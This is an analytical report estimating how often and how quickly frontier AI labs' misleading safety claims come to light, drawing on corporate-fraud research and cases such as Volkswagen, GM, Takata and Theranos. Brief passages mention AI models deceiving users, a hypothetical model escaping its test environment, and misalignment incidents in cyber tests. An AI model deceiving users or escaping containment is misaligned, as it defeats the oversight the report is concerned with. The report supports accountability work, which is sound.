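# How likely and how quickly frontier AI labs' misleading safety claims are exposed

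## Types of misleading claim and what counts as exposure

Frontier labs are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of what the public knows about the safety and capabilities of these models comes from the labs themselves. Anything a lab publishes on these subjects is a self-report, whether it is a technical document, an incident report or a public promise.

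A self-report can be wrong or deliberately misleading. It is hard to estimate how likely the truth is to come out and how long that takes, partly because people use "misleading" for several different things, and partly because cases that stay hidden leave no public record.

### What labs publish, and why outsiders depend on it

The most detailed self-report is usually the system card, which a lab publishes with a model to describe the model's tests, abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers, among other things, whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, how good it is at cyberattacks, and how far it speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers topics including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), conversations about mental health, and whether the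 models deceive their users.

Labs also publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers have done this voluntarily since 2023, and the frameworks differ in their danger thresholds, how often the lab tests, and how drastic a response it commits to.

California has since made part of this compulsory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers with revenues above $500 million to publish a framework. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Labs write these disclosures themselves and can put the summaries in a system card. They may redact material to protect trade secrets or security, but must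 keep the full version for five years.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, that most shared information about developers' practices is what the developers chose to disclose, and that labs know the most about their models' risks. Labs' disclosures often lack the detail outsiders need to check them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) noted in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

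*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. New scoring criteria and newly added companies may explain some of the fall, but most companies scored in both years also dropped. The companies tended to publish safety and capability tests, but with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model that has already seen the answers will score too well.

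Labs sometimes publish unfavorable results about their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that, in one set of tests without its usual added safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

### Five things that people call misleading

A misrepresentation is a false statement, or an omission that makes other statements misleading, on a matter that would change a reasonable reader's judgement. US consumer law uses a similar test. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) judges a claim from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably and considers whether it is likely to affect that consumer's decision. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC uses that group's perspective. Many readers of system cards are experts, so a system card can mislead through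 a technical detail that a casual user would never notice.

The clearest type of misleading claim is a false statement. For example, a lab might write that its model refused 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack when the team that ran the test had recorded 80% and told the author.

A lab can mislead by omission even if every sentence it writes is true. For example, it might write that outside experts tested its model before release, but leave out that they had only two days and an earlier version of the model. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a case about a company's silence towards its investors, the US Supreme Court distinguished such half-truths from pure omissions, where the speaker says nothing on the subject. It held that the securities-fraud rule in question covers half-truths but not pure omissions. The same distinction is useful for AI labs.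 A lab that has never mentioned a model's escape from a test environment has kept a secret, but it has made a misrepresentation if it also writes that its containment has always held.

Selective reporting means publishing only some of the results. Say a lab runs ten tests of whether its model deceives users and publishes the six that went well. If it presents these as "our deception tests", readers will assume there were no others and be misled, whereas calling them a selection at least lets readers know to discount them. This is probably the hardest of the five types to spot from outside, since every published number is correct.

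A broken promise was not necessarily false when the lab made it. For example, a lab might promise to publish test results within a month of each release, do so twice, and then stop. Section 1710 of the state's civil code, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, treats a promise as deceit if the person making it does not intend to keep it. A sincere promise that the lab later drops does not fit that definition, but the lab makes a false statement if it goes on telling people that it keeps its word. Many promises also allow exceptions. OpenAI's promise to publish results from its dangerous-capability tests, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), adds that disclosures "may be redacted or summarized where necessary", so a thin disclosure might not break it.

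The last type is the honest mistake. For example, a lab reports that its model cannot carry out a certain attack, when in fact a bug in the testing software cut every attempt short and nobody noticed. This is not a misrepresentation, provided the lab had reasonable grounds for what it wrote. California's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk likewise exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's civil code also counts it as deceit to assert something untrue without reasonable ground for believing it, so a lab that sincerely believed its claim but never looked at its own test logs would have a weak defence.

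We should make more allowance for honest mistakes in AI safety claims than in claims about most products, because a lab may not know the truth about its own model. Bommasani and colleagues judged that developers alone cannot fully understand the technology or its risks. Anthropic, for example, judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The earlier rating may well have been too optimistic, but calling it a misrepresentation would require evidence of what Anthropic's staff knew, or should have known, when they wrote it.

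### Four types of claim and who could check them

How easily a misleading claim is exposed depends a good deal on who holds the evidence, so this section sorts claims into four types on that basis. The examples are invented.

| Type | Example | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Released-model claim: about a model that outsiders can use and test | "The model refuses to write malware." | Users, academics, rival labs, third-party evaluators |
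| Process claim: about what the lab did | "We tested for six weeks before release." | Staff, contractors, auditors with access to records, regulators, courts |
| Internal claim: a claim, or a silence, about unreleased models or incidents inside the lab | "No model has ever left our test environment." | Staff, a few officials, outsiders whom an incident affected |
| Claim of intent: about what the lab believes, expects or plans | "We will pause if we cannot make the next model safe." | The people who decide, and anyone who later obtains their messages |

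One document can contain several types of claim. In the card for Mythos 5.1, the cyber results are released-model claims. The card also reports that outside testing by the evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of AI research ability. This is a process claim, which METR could contradict. Finally, the card describes how much the model speeds up research inside Anthropic, an internal claim that very few outsiders could dispute.

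Claims about released models are the easiest to check, though outsiders cannot always do so. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users, so most researchers cannot test that version. Bommasani and colleagues reported that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so independent testers risk bans or legal action. Labs also keep changing their systems after release, so a different test result in November does not necessarily show that the lab's figure was false in September.

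An outsider can learn almost nothing about a process claim by using the product. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes how the company contains models during research and monitors how its own staff use them. A ChatGPT customer cannot observe any of that. Auditors could learn more, but Brundage and colleagues, who propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, say that only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They also say that nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level. For now, outsiders have to take even a process claim that has passed an audit partly on trust.

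Even fewer people can check claims about models used inside labs. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) wrote in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that these models get limited outside oversight and that developers have little guidance on what to disclose about them. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months. But the Legislature made these submissions confidential and exempted them from the state's public records law, so an official might notice that a summary contradicts a lab's public claims without the public ever finding out.

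Claims of intent are difficult in a different way, because the best evidence is in people's heads or in messages that outsiders rarely see. A lab's later conduct is some evidence of what it intended, but a lab that doesn't do what it said it would can always answer that circumstances changed, and sometimes that will be true.

### Exposure, detection likelihood and time to exposure

A claim is exposed when evidence contradicting it becomes public. Anyone can publish the evidence, including a newspaper, a court, a graduate student with access to the model, or the lab itself in a correction. Exposure does not require a confession or a lost lawsuit. Confidential reports to regulators and rumours without evidence do not count.

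Time to exposure runs from the first misleading statement or omission until evidence that it was misleading becomes public. Suppose a lab claims in January 2024 to have run a safety test that it never ran. In June 2024 an employee tells a state official, in March 2025 a newspaper publishes internal messages showing the claim was false, and that September the lab admits the truth. The time to exposure is 14 months, from January 2024 to March 2025.

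Detection likelihood is the share of all misrepresentations, known and unknown, that are ever exposed. It excludes honest mistakes, although evidence against them can become public in the same way. The share is hard to estimate because researchers can count the exposed cases but have no list of the rest.

### Known-cases bias

Counts of exposed secrets are subject to known-cases bias, because they leave out secrets that are still hidden, including those that will never come out. Suppose that frontier labs have 100 damaging secrets between them, and that 30 come out, after two years on average. If the other 70 come out later, after 12 years on average, the average for all 100 is nine years. If the other 70 never come out, the detection likelihood is 30% and the full set has no average delay, because most of the secrets have no end date. An observer who sees only the first 30 cases would find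 a two-year average either way, and couldn't tell from them that there were 100 secrets.

The short history of frontier labs makes this problem worse. Labs began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, so as of December 2026 no misleading statement in one can have taken more than four years to be exposed. Any list of exposed cases will therefore show short delays, even if such statements usually take much longer to expose.

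Economists know the problem from cartels, groups of firms that secretly fix prices. Studies of discovered cartels had produced an estimate of about 15% a year. Harrington and Wei's *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* showed that this is the yearly chance that a cartel ends, either because the authorities catch it or because it collapses by itself. Many writers had taken it for the chance of getting caught. In the simplest version of the model, where every cartel faces the same odds, the authorities might catch 15% of active cartels a year and miss none in the long run, or catch 1.5% a year and miss nine in ten. Discovered cartels would have the same lifespans in either case, so their lifespans can't be used to work out how many others escaped.

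The estimate of average cartel lifespan is more reliable. If all cartels face the same odds of discovery and collapse, the discovered ones last as long on average as the rest. If the odds differ, the average can be too low, because cartels that are easy to catch have short lives and are over-represented among known cases, or too high, because unstable cartels often collapse before anyone finds them. In most of Harrington and Wei's simulations the error was below 20%, and in the worst cases it was about a third.

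The average delay among known cases is probably a less reliable guide for AI labs than for cartels. Thousands of people can test a claim about a released model within days, while perhaps a dozen employees know the facts behind a claim about an internal one. That gap is likely to be wider than the differences between cartels in those simulations, and it lowers the average delay among known cases. Recorded starting dates also make delays look shorter. Harrington and Wei point out that a cartel's official starting date tends to fall after the true start, because it is usually the earliest date for which evidence exists or one that the firms negotiated with the authorities. Similarly, the first misleading statement that anyone finds from a lab may not be the first that the lab made.

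## How much corporate fraud comes to light, after how long and through whom

One way to get around known-cases bias is to find a time when some companies suddenly came under much closer scrutiny than others. If people find three times as much fraud at those companies, about two-thirds of fraud probably goes unnoticed in ordinary times. Such a time came when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, and economists used it to make this comparison.

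### The Arthur Andersen experiment

Andersen was one of the five biggest auditors in the United States. Its clients in 2001 included about a fifth of large listed companies, among them Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke that October. All of these companies had to find a new auditor, and the new auditors had strong reasons to check the books carefully because they didn't want to take on another Enron. Journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also suspicious of these companies.

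Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this episode to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. They started from a rule of conditional probability:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) ÷ Pr(caught | fraud)

The left side is the share of companies that commit fraud. The first term on the right is the share that commit fraud and get caught, which researchers can count. The last term is the detection likelihood, which nobody can observe directly.

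The rule holds separately for former Andersen clients and for all other companies. Dividing one version by the other gives:

[Pr(caught | fraud, other) × Pr(fraud | other)] ÷ [Pr(caught | fraud, Andersen) × Pr(fraud | Andersen)] = Pr(fraud and caught | other) ÷ Pr(fraud and caught | Andersen)

Everything to the right of the equals sign is observable. To simplify the left, the economists assumed that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies before the collapse, so the two Pr(fraud) terms cancel. They also assumed that the scrutiny afterwards exposed every fraud at former Andersen clients, which makes Pr(caught | fraud, Andersen) equal to 1. That leaves:

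Pr(caught | fraud, other) = Pr(fraud and caught | other) ÷ Pr(fraud and caught | Andersen)

If, hypothetically, fraud came to light at 3% of former Andersen clients and 1% of other companies, the chance of detecting a fraud at the other companies would be one in three.

The sample had 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. These frauds were already under way, so the expectation of extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. They repeated the calculation with four measures of fraud, two of which rely on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, or on investors' lawsuits in general.

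| Measure | What it counts | Cases | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor-detected fraud | Investor lawsuits over frauds that came out through an auditor's resignation or critical opinion | 21 | 0.29 |
| Restatements | Companies' corrections to past accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Securities lawsuits | Class actions alleging that a company misled its investors, about its accounts or anything else | 63 | 0.47 |
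| SEC enforcement | SEC actions over accounting or auditing misconduct | 59 | 0.52 |

The best estimate in "How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" is that 33% of corporate frauds come to light, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. It pools auditor-detected frauds and restatements, the kinds of misconduct a new auditor is most likely to find. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that by 0.33 implies that about 10% were committing securities fraud, whether or not it was ever detected.

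The cases counted here as fraud are a somewhat wider group than misrepresentations in the sense this report uses. The lawsuits settled before any court ruled on intent, and a company can restate its accounts after an honest mistake.

### How far to trust the one-third figure

Dyck and colleagues treat 0.33 as an upper bound, because the extra scrutiny surely missed some fraud. If it caught 80% of the fraud at former Andersen clients, the detection likelihood elsewhere would be 80% of that, or about 0.27. Missed fraud is a bigger problem for the securities lawsuits, which include cases like that of the auction house Sotheby's. Its shareholders sued because it had not told them how much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival Christie's, and a new auditor would probably not find a price-fixing deal in the accounts. The Enron scandal also made people warier of companies in general,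 which would have raised detection in the comparison group and pushed the estimate up further.

The assumption that Andersen's clients were as honest as other companies could cause an error in the opposite direction. The economists checked eight indicators for 1998 to 2000 and found no statistically significant evidence that these clients behaved worse. Still, 16.4% of them had restatements for those years, compared with 13.7% of other companies. The gap could be due to chance, but if Andersen's clients did behave worse, the restatement estimate would rise from 0.34 to about 0.40.

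Some of the estimates are also sensitive to which companies are included. The estimate from auditor-detected frauds is based on only 21 cases, and leaving out communications and transport companies raises it from 0.29 to 0.59. The estimate from restatements should get more weight because it stays between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region the economists remove.

A fraud that went undetected during the window of about two years might still have come out later, in 2010 for example. If the scrutiny had merely brought discoveries forward, former Andersen clients should have had fewer frauds left to find in the following years. But from 2004 to 2006, the two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly on any of the three measures tested. This suggests that much of the extra fraud found would otherwise have stayed hidden, although two more years of data can't rule out discovery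 a decade later.

Other economists have used statistical models instead of a natural experiment. Wang (2013) modelled both the propensity to commit fraud and the likelihood that it is detected. Because researchers observe only detected frauds, separating the two depends on assumptions about what affects one and not the other. Dyck and colleagues, whose own estimate is 10%, interpret an earlier model of this kind by Wang and co-authors as implying that 10–15% of companies newly listed between 1995 and 2005 committed fraud. Zakolyukina (2018) modelled chief executives' decisions to manipulate earnings and estimated that 73% of them do so, with only a 6% likelihood of detection.

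Zakolyukina's definition covers many breaches of accounting rules, so restatements are the closest comparison. Even there, Zakolyukina's estimate is 0.06 and the Andersen estimate is 0.34. The two don't strictly conflict, because the Andersen estimate is a ceiling, but a reader who wants a single number should know that a serious study using a different method got a result less than a fifth as large.

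*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) compares federal enforcement actions with restatements and gets a much more reassuring detection rate of roughly 40%, or 80% if half the restatements were innocent. But a company that restates its accounts has already told the public that they were wrong, so the comparison measures how often the authorities act on known errors. It leaves out misstatements that nobody ever corrected.

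### Who reveals it

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They screened out lawsuits that looked frivolous, then searched about 800 news articles per case to find who first prompted the fraud's exposure. This was not always the person who became famous for it. For example, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, although the press called an employee, Sherron Watkins, the Enron whistleblower.

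In the October 2009 manuscript of the article, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) had 216 cases. Managers or the board revealed 64 of them. The other 152 divide as follows:

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short-sellers | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 13% |
| Media | 13% |
| Auditors | 11% |
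| SEC | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

The short-sellers' share is more of a guess than the rest. A short-seller was the visible source in only five of the 22 cases credited to them. The economists assigned the other 17 after finding unusually heavy bets against the shares shortly before the news broke. The employees' share may be too low, because an employee may have secretly tipped off a journalist or analyst who seems to have found a fraud alone.

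Employees come across evidence of fraud in the course of their work, and Dyck and colleagues thought that few if any frauds could happen without several employees knowing. But in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported losing the job, leaving under pressure or having their duties changed significantly after speaking up. Journalists have better incentives to expose fraud, at least when the story is big. When the economists weighted cases by the size of the fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%.

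Auditors check companies' accounts, yet they revealed only 6% of the externally exposed frauds before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 and 24% after it. The Act barred them from selling consulting services to the companies they audited and gave independent directors the power to hire and fire them. Several other reforms arrived at about the same time, and the audit firm Arthur Andersen had just collapsed, so the increase can't be attributed to any one change. Auditors might prefer to keep quiet because half of those who revealed a fraud lost the client within months, compared with about 15% at companies where someone else revealed it.

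Companies often announce their own misconduct. Karpoff and colleagues could identify the first announcement in 371 enforcement cases, and in 194 of them (52%) it was the company disclosing an accounting irregularity. Dyck and colleagues credited managers and boards with only 30% of cases, perhaps partly because Dyck's team credited the whistleblower when a company confessed because someone was about to expose it. An AI lab's voluntary correction may also be partly due to an employee or reporter whom the public never hears about.

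### How long it takes

For frauds that do come to light, two years is a reasonable middle estimate of the time to exposure, though the sources measure different things. Dyck and colleagues listed 122 frauds with SEC enforcement releases, covering 369 company-years of misconduct, or about three years each. The same calculation gives about two years for the securities lawsuits. These averages are rough because part of a year may be counted as a full year.

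Corporate misconduct usually becomes public some time after it ends, and the official record comes later still. Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2014), in *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*, reconstructed the history of 1,099 SEC cases from news reports, company filings and court documents. Investors sued a median of 23 days after the first public news of misconduct, while the SEC took a median of 991 days to issue its first accounting release.

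The software company Computer Associates misreported more than $500 million in revenue between 1998 and 2000. The *New York Times* described the practice in detail on April 29, 2001, but the first SEC accounting release on the case didn't follow until January 2004. Dating the exposure by that release would put it some five years after the earliest misreporting, which is nearly three years too late. Anyone who dates the exposure of AI labs' misleading safety claims by lawsuits or regulators' findings could make the same mistake.

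The most recent figures come from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. It draws on members' reports of 2,402 cases they investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third were detected within six months, and 5% ran for more than five years. Tips led to 43% of detections, internal audit to 15% and management review to 13%. More than half of the tips came from employees.

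Most of these cases are not much like a lab misleading the public. ACFE counts people who enrich themselves by abusing their employer's resources, so the company is usually the victim, and 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of its assets. False financial statements, which appeared in 6% of cases, are more like misleading safety claims, and those cases lasted a median of 24 months. Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, compared with eight for those by ordinary employees, perhaps because senior people can more easily keep others from looking. A lab's senior staff would normally approve its main safety claims, so the longer figures are probably the better guide.

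Even these figures understate how long it takes for fraud to become public, because ACFE measures the time until the organisation finds out. Only 1% of the organisations alerted the media afterwards. A lab could likewise discover within a month that a published test result was wrong and never tell anyone outside the lab.

Known-cases bias affects all of these durations. If only a third of frauds ever come out, the median fraud stays hidden for good.

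### What exposure costs the company

A company that gets caught usually loses far more money from lost business than from fines. Karpoff and colleagues examined all 585 US enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation that began between 1978 and 2002. Fines and settlements averaged $23.5 million per company, while the companies lost an average of 38% of their market value as the news came out.

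The economists attributed about a quarter of that fall to investors correcting their view of the company's finances, which undid the earlier inflation of the share price. They attributed 9% to expected legal penalties and the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation, meaning that customers, suppliers and lenders would demand better terms or go elsewhere. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08.

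This loss is a weaker deterrent than its size suggests, because it falls only on companies that get caught. If one in three is caught, the expected extra loss drops to about one dollar for each dollar of inflation. The managers who decide whether to mislead investors also often own only a small part of the company, so other people bear most of the loss.

A lab would probably lose less reputation over a misleading safety claim than over false financial accounts. False accounts hurt the investors and lenders a company needs for its next funding round. If a lab exaggerates how well it tested a model for help with biological weapons, the people at risk are mostly members of the public who have no contract with the lab to cancel. Business customers might leave if they concluded that the lab's other claims were unreliable too, but they would have less reason to if the model still worked well for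 them and rival labs looked no better.

### How well the figures transfer to AI labs

Financial fraud is easier to establish than a misleading safety claim. Accounting rules define what a company may count as revenue, so an auditor can show that a reported figure is wrong. No comparable rules define when a lab may call the risk from its model "low". Two competent experts could disagree about whether the same test results justify that description, so a misleading claim may never count as exposed.

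False accounts also tend to become hard to maintain, because a company with invented revenue eventually runs short of real money. Dyck and colleagues found that when managers or boards revealed a fraud themselves, they usually did so in connection with a change of management or an economic or financial crisis. Skipping a safety test creates no such shortage for a lab, and if the model never causes the harm that the test was meant to find, nothing forces the lab to revisit its claim.

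Many of the people who catch financial fraud would also have little to work with at a private lab. Short-sellers, analysts, shareholders, securities lawyers, the SEC and financial auditors together revealed 79 of the 152 externally exposed frauds, or 52%. They mostly depend on traded shares and audited accounts. Without these groups, exposures would not necessarily fall by half, since others might have found some of the same frauds. But few others could take their place in checking safety claims. US law has required annual audits of listed companies' accounts since the 1930s, whereas outside checks on labs' safety claims are recent and mostly happen on terms the labs agree to.

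The remaining 48% came from employees, journalists, industry regulators, and clients or competitors. AI labs also deal with all of these groups. Journalists may well be more active in covering frontier labs than they were in the corporate data, since they favour large and famous companies and these labs are both. Rivals and users can also test a released model themselves, whereas outsiders cannot inspect a company's ledger.

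The one-third figure is therefore a starting point for a forecast about labs, and probably a poor one for any single type of claim. It seems too low for a false statement about a popular released model, which thousands of people can check. It is probably too high for process and internal claims, because the Andersen experiment worked best on misconduct that a new auditor could find in the books, and a lab's false account of its own testing is more like Sotheby's hidden price-fixing.

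### What a stock-market listing adds

None of these studies compares listed companies with similar unlisted ones, so the effect of a listing is partly guesswork. A listing does attract people with a financial reason to scrutinize the company. Specialist law firms watch for large falls in share prices, then search the company's reports for misleading statements and sue. Analysts study the company for investors, and short-sellers can profit from finding problems.

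In the Andersen experiment, the detection likelihood for securities lawsuits was 0.47 among large listed companies and 0.29 among smaller ones. Dyck and colleagues attribute the difference to lawyers having less to gain from suing a company with little money. A frontier lab with listed shares would be a very attractive target for such lawsuits.

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the company made the title's claim in a securities filing. Because the filing makes this internal claim a statement to investors, they could sue if it turned out to be false and important to the share price. A few internal claims may therefore become riskier to exaggerate.

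Under the filing, the new shareholders can sue or sell their shares, but they have little power to demand answers before anything goes wrong. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), a trust elects most of the board, and a single share held through the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

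Lawsuits also tend to come after someone else has exposed the fraud. Law firms were the first to reveal only 3% of the externally exposed frauds, and Sotheby's shareholders sued after the Justice Department had already brought charges. A suit can still make documents public and make misleading people more expensive. But investors have to care enough to sue, and a misleading paragraph in a system card might barely move the share price. This is especially true of Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, which have been listed for years and get most of their value from advertising.

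A stock-market listing probably helps least when a lab stays silent, because the securities-fraud rule at issue in *Macquarie* lets investors sue over half-truths but not over pure omissions.

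## How long companies have hidden safety problems

Companies that misled people about how safe their products were or how well they worked are a closer comparison for AI labs than companies that committed financial fraud. In five well-documented cases of such product deception, the truth took five to 20 years to come out, compared with about two years for a typical exposed financial fraud.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

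In 2006, Volkswagen engineers realised they could not build a diesel car that would both meet strict new US pollution limits and attract enough American buyers. Instead, they wrote software that recognised the standard laboratory test and kept emissions low only during the test. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted this in its plea agreement with the Justice Department.

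Some engineers objected to the software, but at a meeting in November 2006 a supervisor approved it and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. A year later, another supervisor was promoting the cars as "green diesel". In 2012, engineers suspected that the software was causing hardware failures and explained the software to two more supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used.

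Volkswagen had been selling cars rigged to pass emissions tests for about five years when researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three vehicles on real roads. The two Volkswagens among them emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and spent more than a year giving California's regulator false explanations, such as differences in driving patterns. Regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On August 19, 2015, an employee went off the script supervisors had approved and told California officials that some cars treated emissions differently during tests. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the violation on September 18.

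### General Motors' ignition switch

Before General Motors (GM) began selling the Saturn Ion in 2002, tests showed that the car's ignition switch turned too easily. A driver's knee could knock the key out of position, shutting off the engine and power steering and disabling the airbags. In a 2015 agreement with the Justice Department, GM admitted that the engineer in charge had approved the switch despite the tests.

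Drivers and car journalists soon noticed the stalling. In June 2005, GM acknowledged that a driver could turn off the engine by accident, but told a newspaper that it didn't consider this a safety issue. Its engineers seem to have believed this, because they had not yet realized that the switch could affect the airbags. Even so, GM kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting the federal car-safety regulator's attention.

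By spring 2012, some of GM's engineers, supervisors and lawyers knew that a defective ignition switch could disable airbags in fatal crashes. The law gave GM five working days to report a safety defect, but the company took about 20 months. Meanwhile, dealers kept selling used cars with the switch, under a GM certificate that covered the ignition system.

The evidence that did most to make GM act came from a lawyer for the family of a woman killed in Georgia. In April 2013 the lawyer showed the switch engineer X-rays of an older and a newer switch, whose internal parts were visibly different. The engineer had ordered the improvement in 2006 without changing the part number, so even GM's investigators couldn't work out why only the older cars failed. GM settled the case for $5 million that August, after its outside lawyers warned that a jury would find the switch defective. It announced a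 recall in February 2014.

The delay was nearly nine years, counting from the 2005 statement. If that statement was an honest mistake, the delay was about 20 months, counting from when staff learned about the airbags. It could be similarly unclear when to start counting if an AI lab sincerely calls a risk low, later learns otherwise and doesn't correct itself.

### Takata's airbags

Takata, a Japanese company, was one of the world's largest airbag makers. Some of its inflators, the metal canisters that fill the airbag with gas, could rupture and spray metal fragments at people in the car. According to the Justice Department's *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion*, the company admitted knowing from about 2000 that some inflators had failed tests. It sent carmakers falsified reports, some of which left out the ruptures.

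A Takata airbag ruptured in Switzerland in 2003 and another in Alabama in 2004. Takata called the first rupture an isolated event, and Honda, which made the car involved in the second, said Takata had assured it that the second was an anomaly. After three more ruptures in 2007, Honda settled with the victims for undisclosed sums, according to press reports cited in *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff.

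Honda's first recall over Takata airbags, in November 2008, covered only about 4,000 cars. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Takata Airbag Inflator Ruptures* (2015) records that the regulator opened an inquiry into Honda's recalls a year later and closed it after six months, saying it had too little information to find that Honda had acted too slowly. Senior Takata executives learned in 2009 that employees had falsified reports, but disciplined nobody until 2015, according to DW's *Takata pleads guilty in airbag scandal, fined $1 billion* (2017).

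In November 2014, the *New York Times* published the accounts of two former Takata employees. They said that Takata had secretly tested 50 inflators from scrapyards after the Alabama accident, and that executives ordered technicians to delete the results after two inflators cracked. Takata denied the allegations. Six months later, the company declared almost 34 million inflators in US cars defective.

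### Theranos's blood tests

Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed it could run fast, accurate tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. It raised more than $700 million from investors, according to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018). Prosecutors said the fraud against investors began in 2010, and the company began testing the public in Walgreens pharmacies in autumn 2013.

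*USA v. Holmes* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruling that upheld the convictions of Theranos's chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, and its president, Ramesh Balwani, describes how the company hid the problems with its blood-testing device. The device ran only 12 types of test, and staff ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines. At demonstrations for investors, a device appeared to analyse their blood while doing nothing, and some of the samples went to ordinary machines out of sight. Holmes put drug companies' logos on favourable reports that those companies had not endorsed. Employees warned Holmes and Balwani that the device kept failing quality checks, but the two dismissed the warnings or blamed something else.

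The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the company in October 2015, with help from former employees. Federal inspectors arrived unannounced around the same time and concluded that the laboratory's failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy".

### DuPont's PFOA pollution

DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In a 2004 complaint, the EPA alleged that DuPont had known since 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and had later found it in the local water supply. The EPA alleged that the law required DuPont to report both findings and that it had reported neither. DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability.

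The information came out because a local farmer, Wilbur Tennant, suspected that waste from DuPont's plant was killing his cattle, and sued in 1999. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained thousands of internal documents through the case and sent the main findings to the EPA in March 2001, about 20 years after the first finding that DuPont should have reported.

Hardly anyone outside the industry would have thought to test water for PFOA, and the illnesses were common and had many possible causes. A later settlement set up a scientific panel, which used data from about 69,000 residents. The panel took until 2012 to establish probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

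Much of the DuPont case concerns silence rather than false statements, so the closest comparison is a lab that says nothing about an incident with an unreleased model. Unlike such a lab, DuPont had a clear legal duty to report what it knew.

### Companies charged with faking AI

In April 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. Saniger allegedly told them that Nate's AI could complete online purchases without human help except in rare cases. According to the indictment, the AI completed effectively none, and contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. The news site The Information had reported in June 2022 that people were handling most of the orders.

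Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. The SEC found in January 2025 that the company had made misleading statements about the system between November 2021 and May 2023, including a claim that it removed the need for human order-takers. In fact, workers had to step in for the vast majority of orders. Presto, a listed company, had revealed the extent of this human help in its securities filings by December 2023.

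Starting in 2019, the investment adviser Delphia claimed that it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments, but it had no such system. The company admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021, but the public didn't find out until March 2024, when the SEC announced a $225,000 fine.

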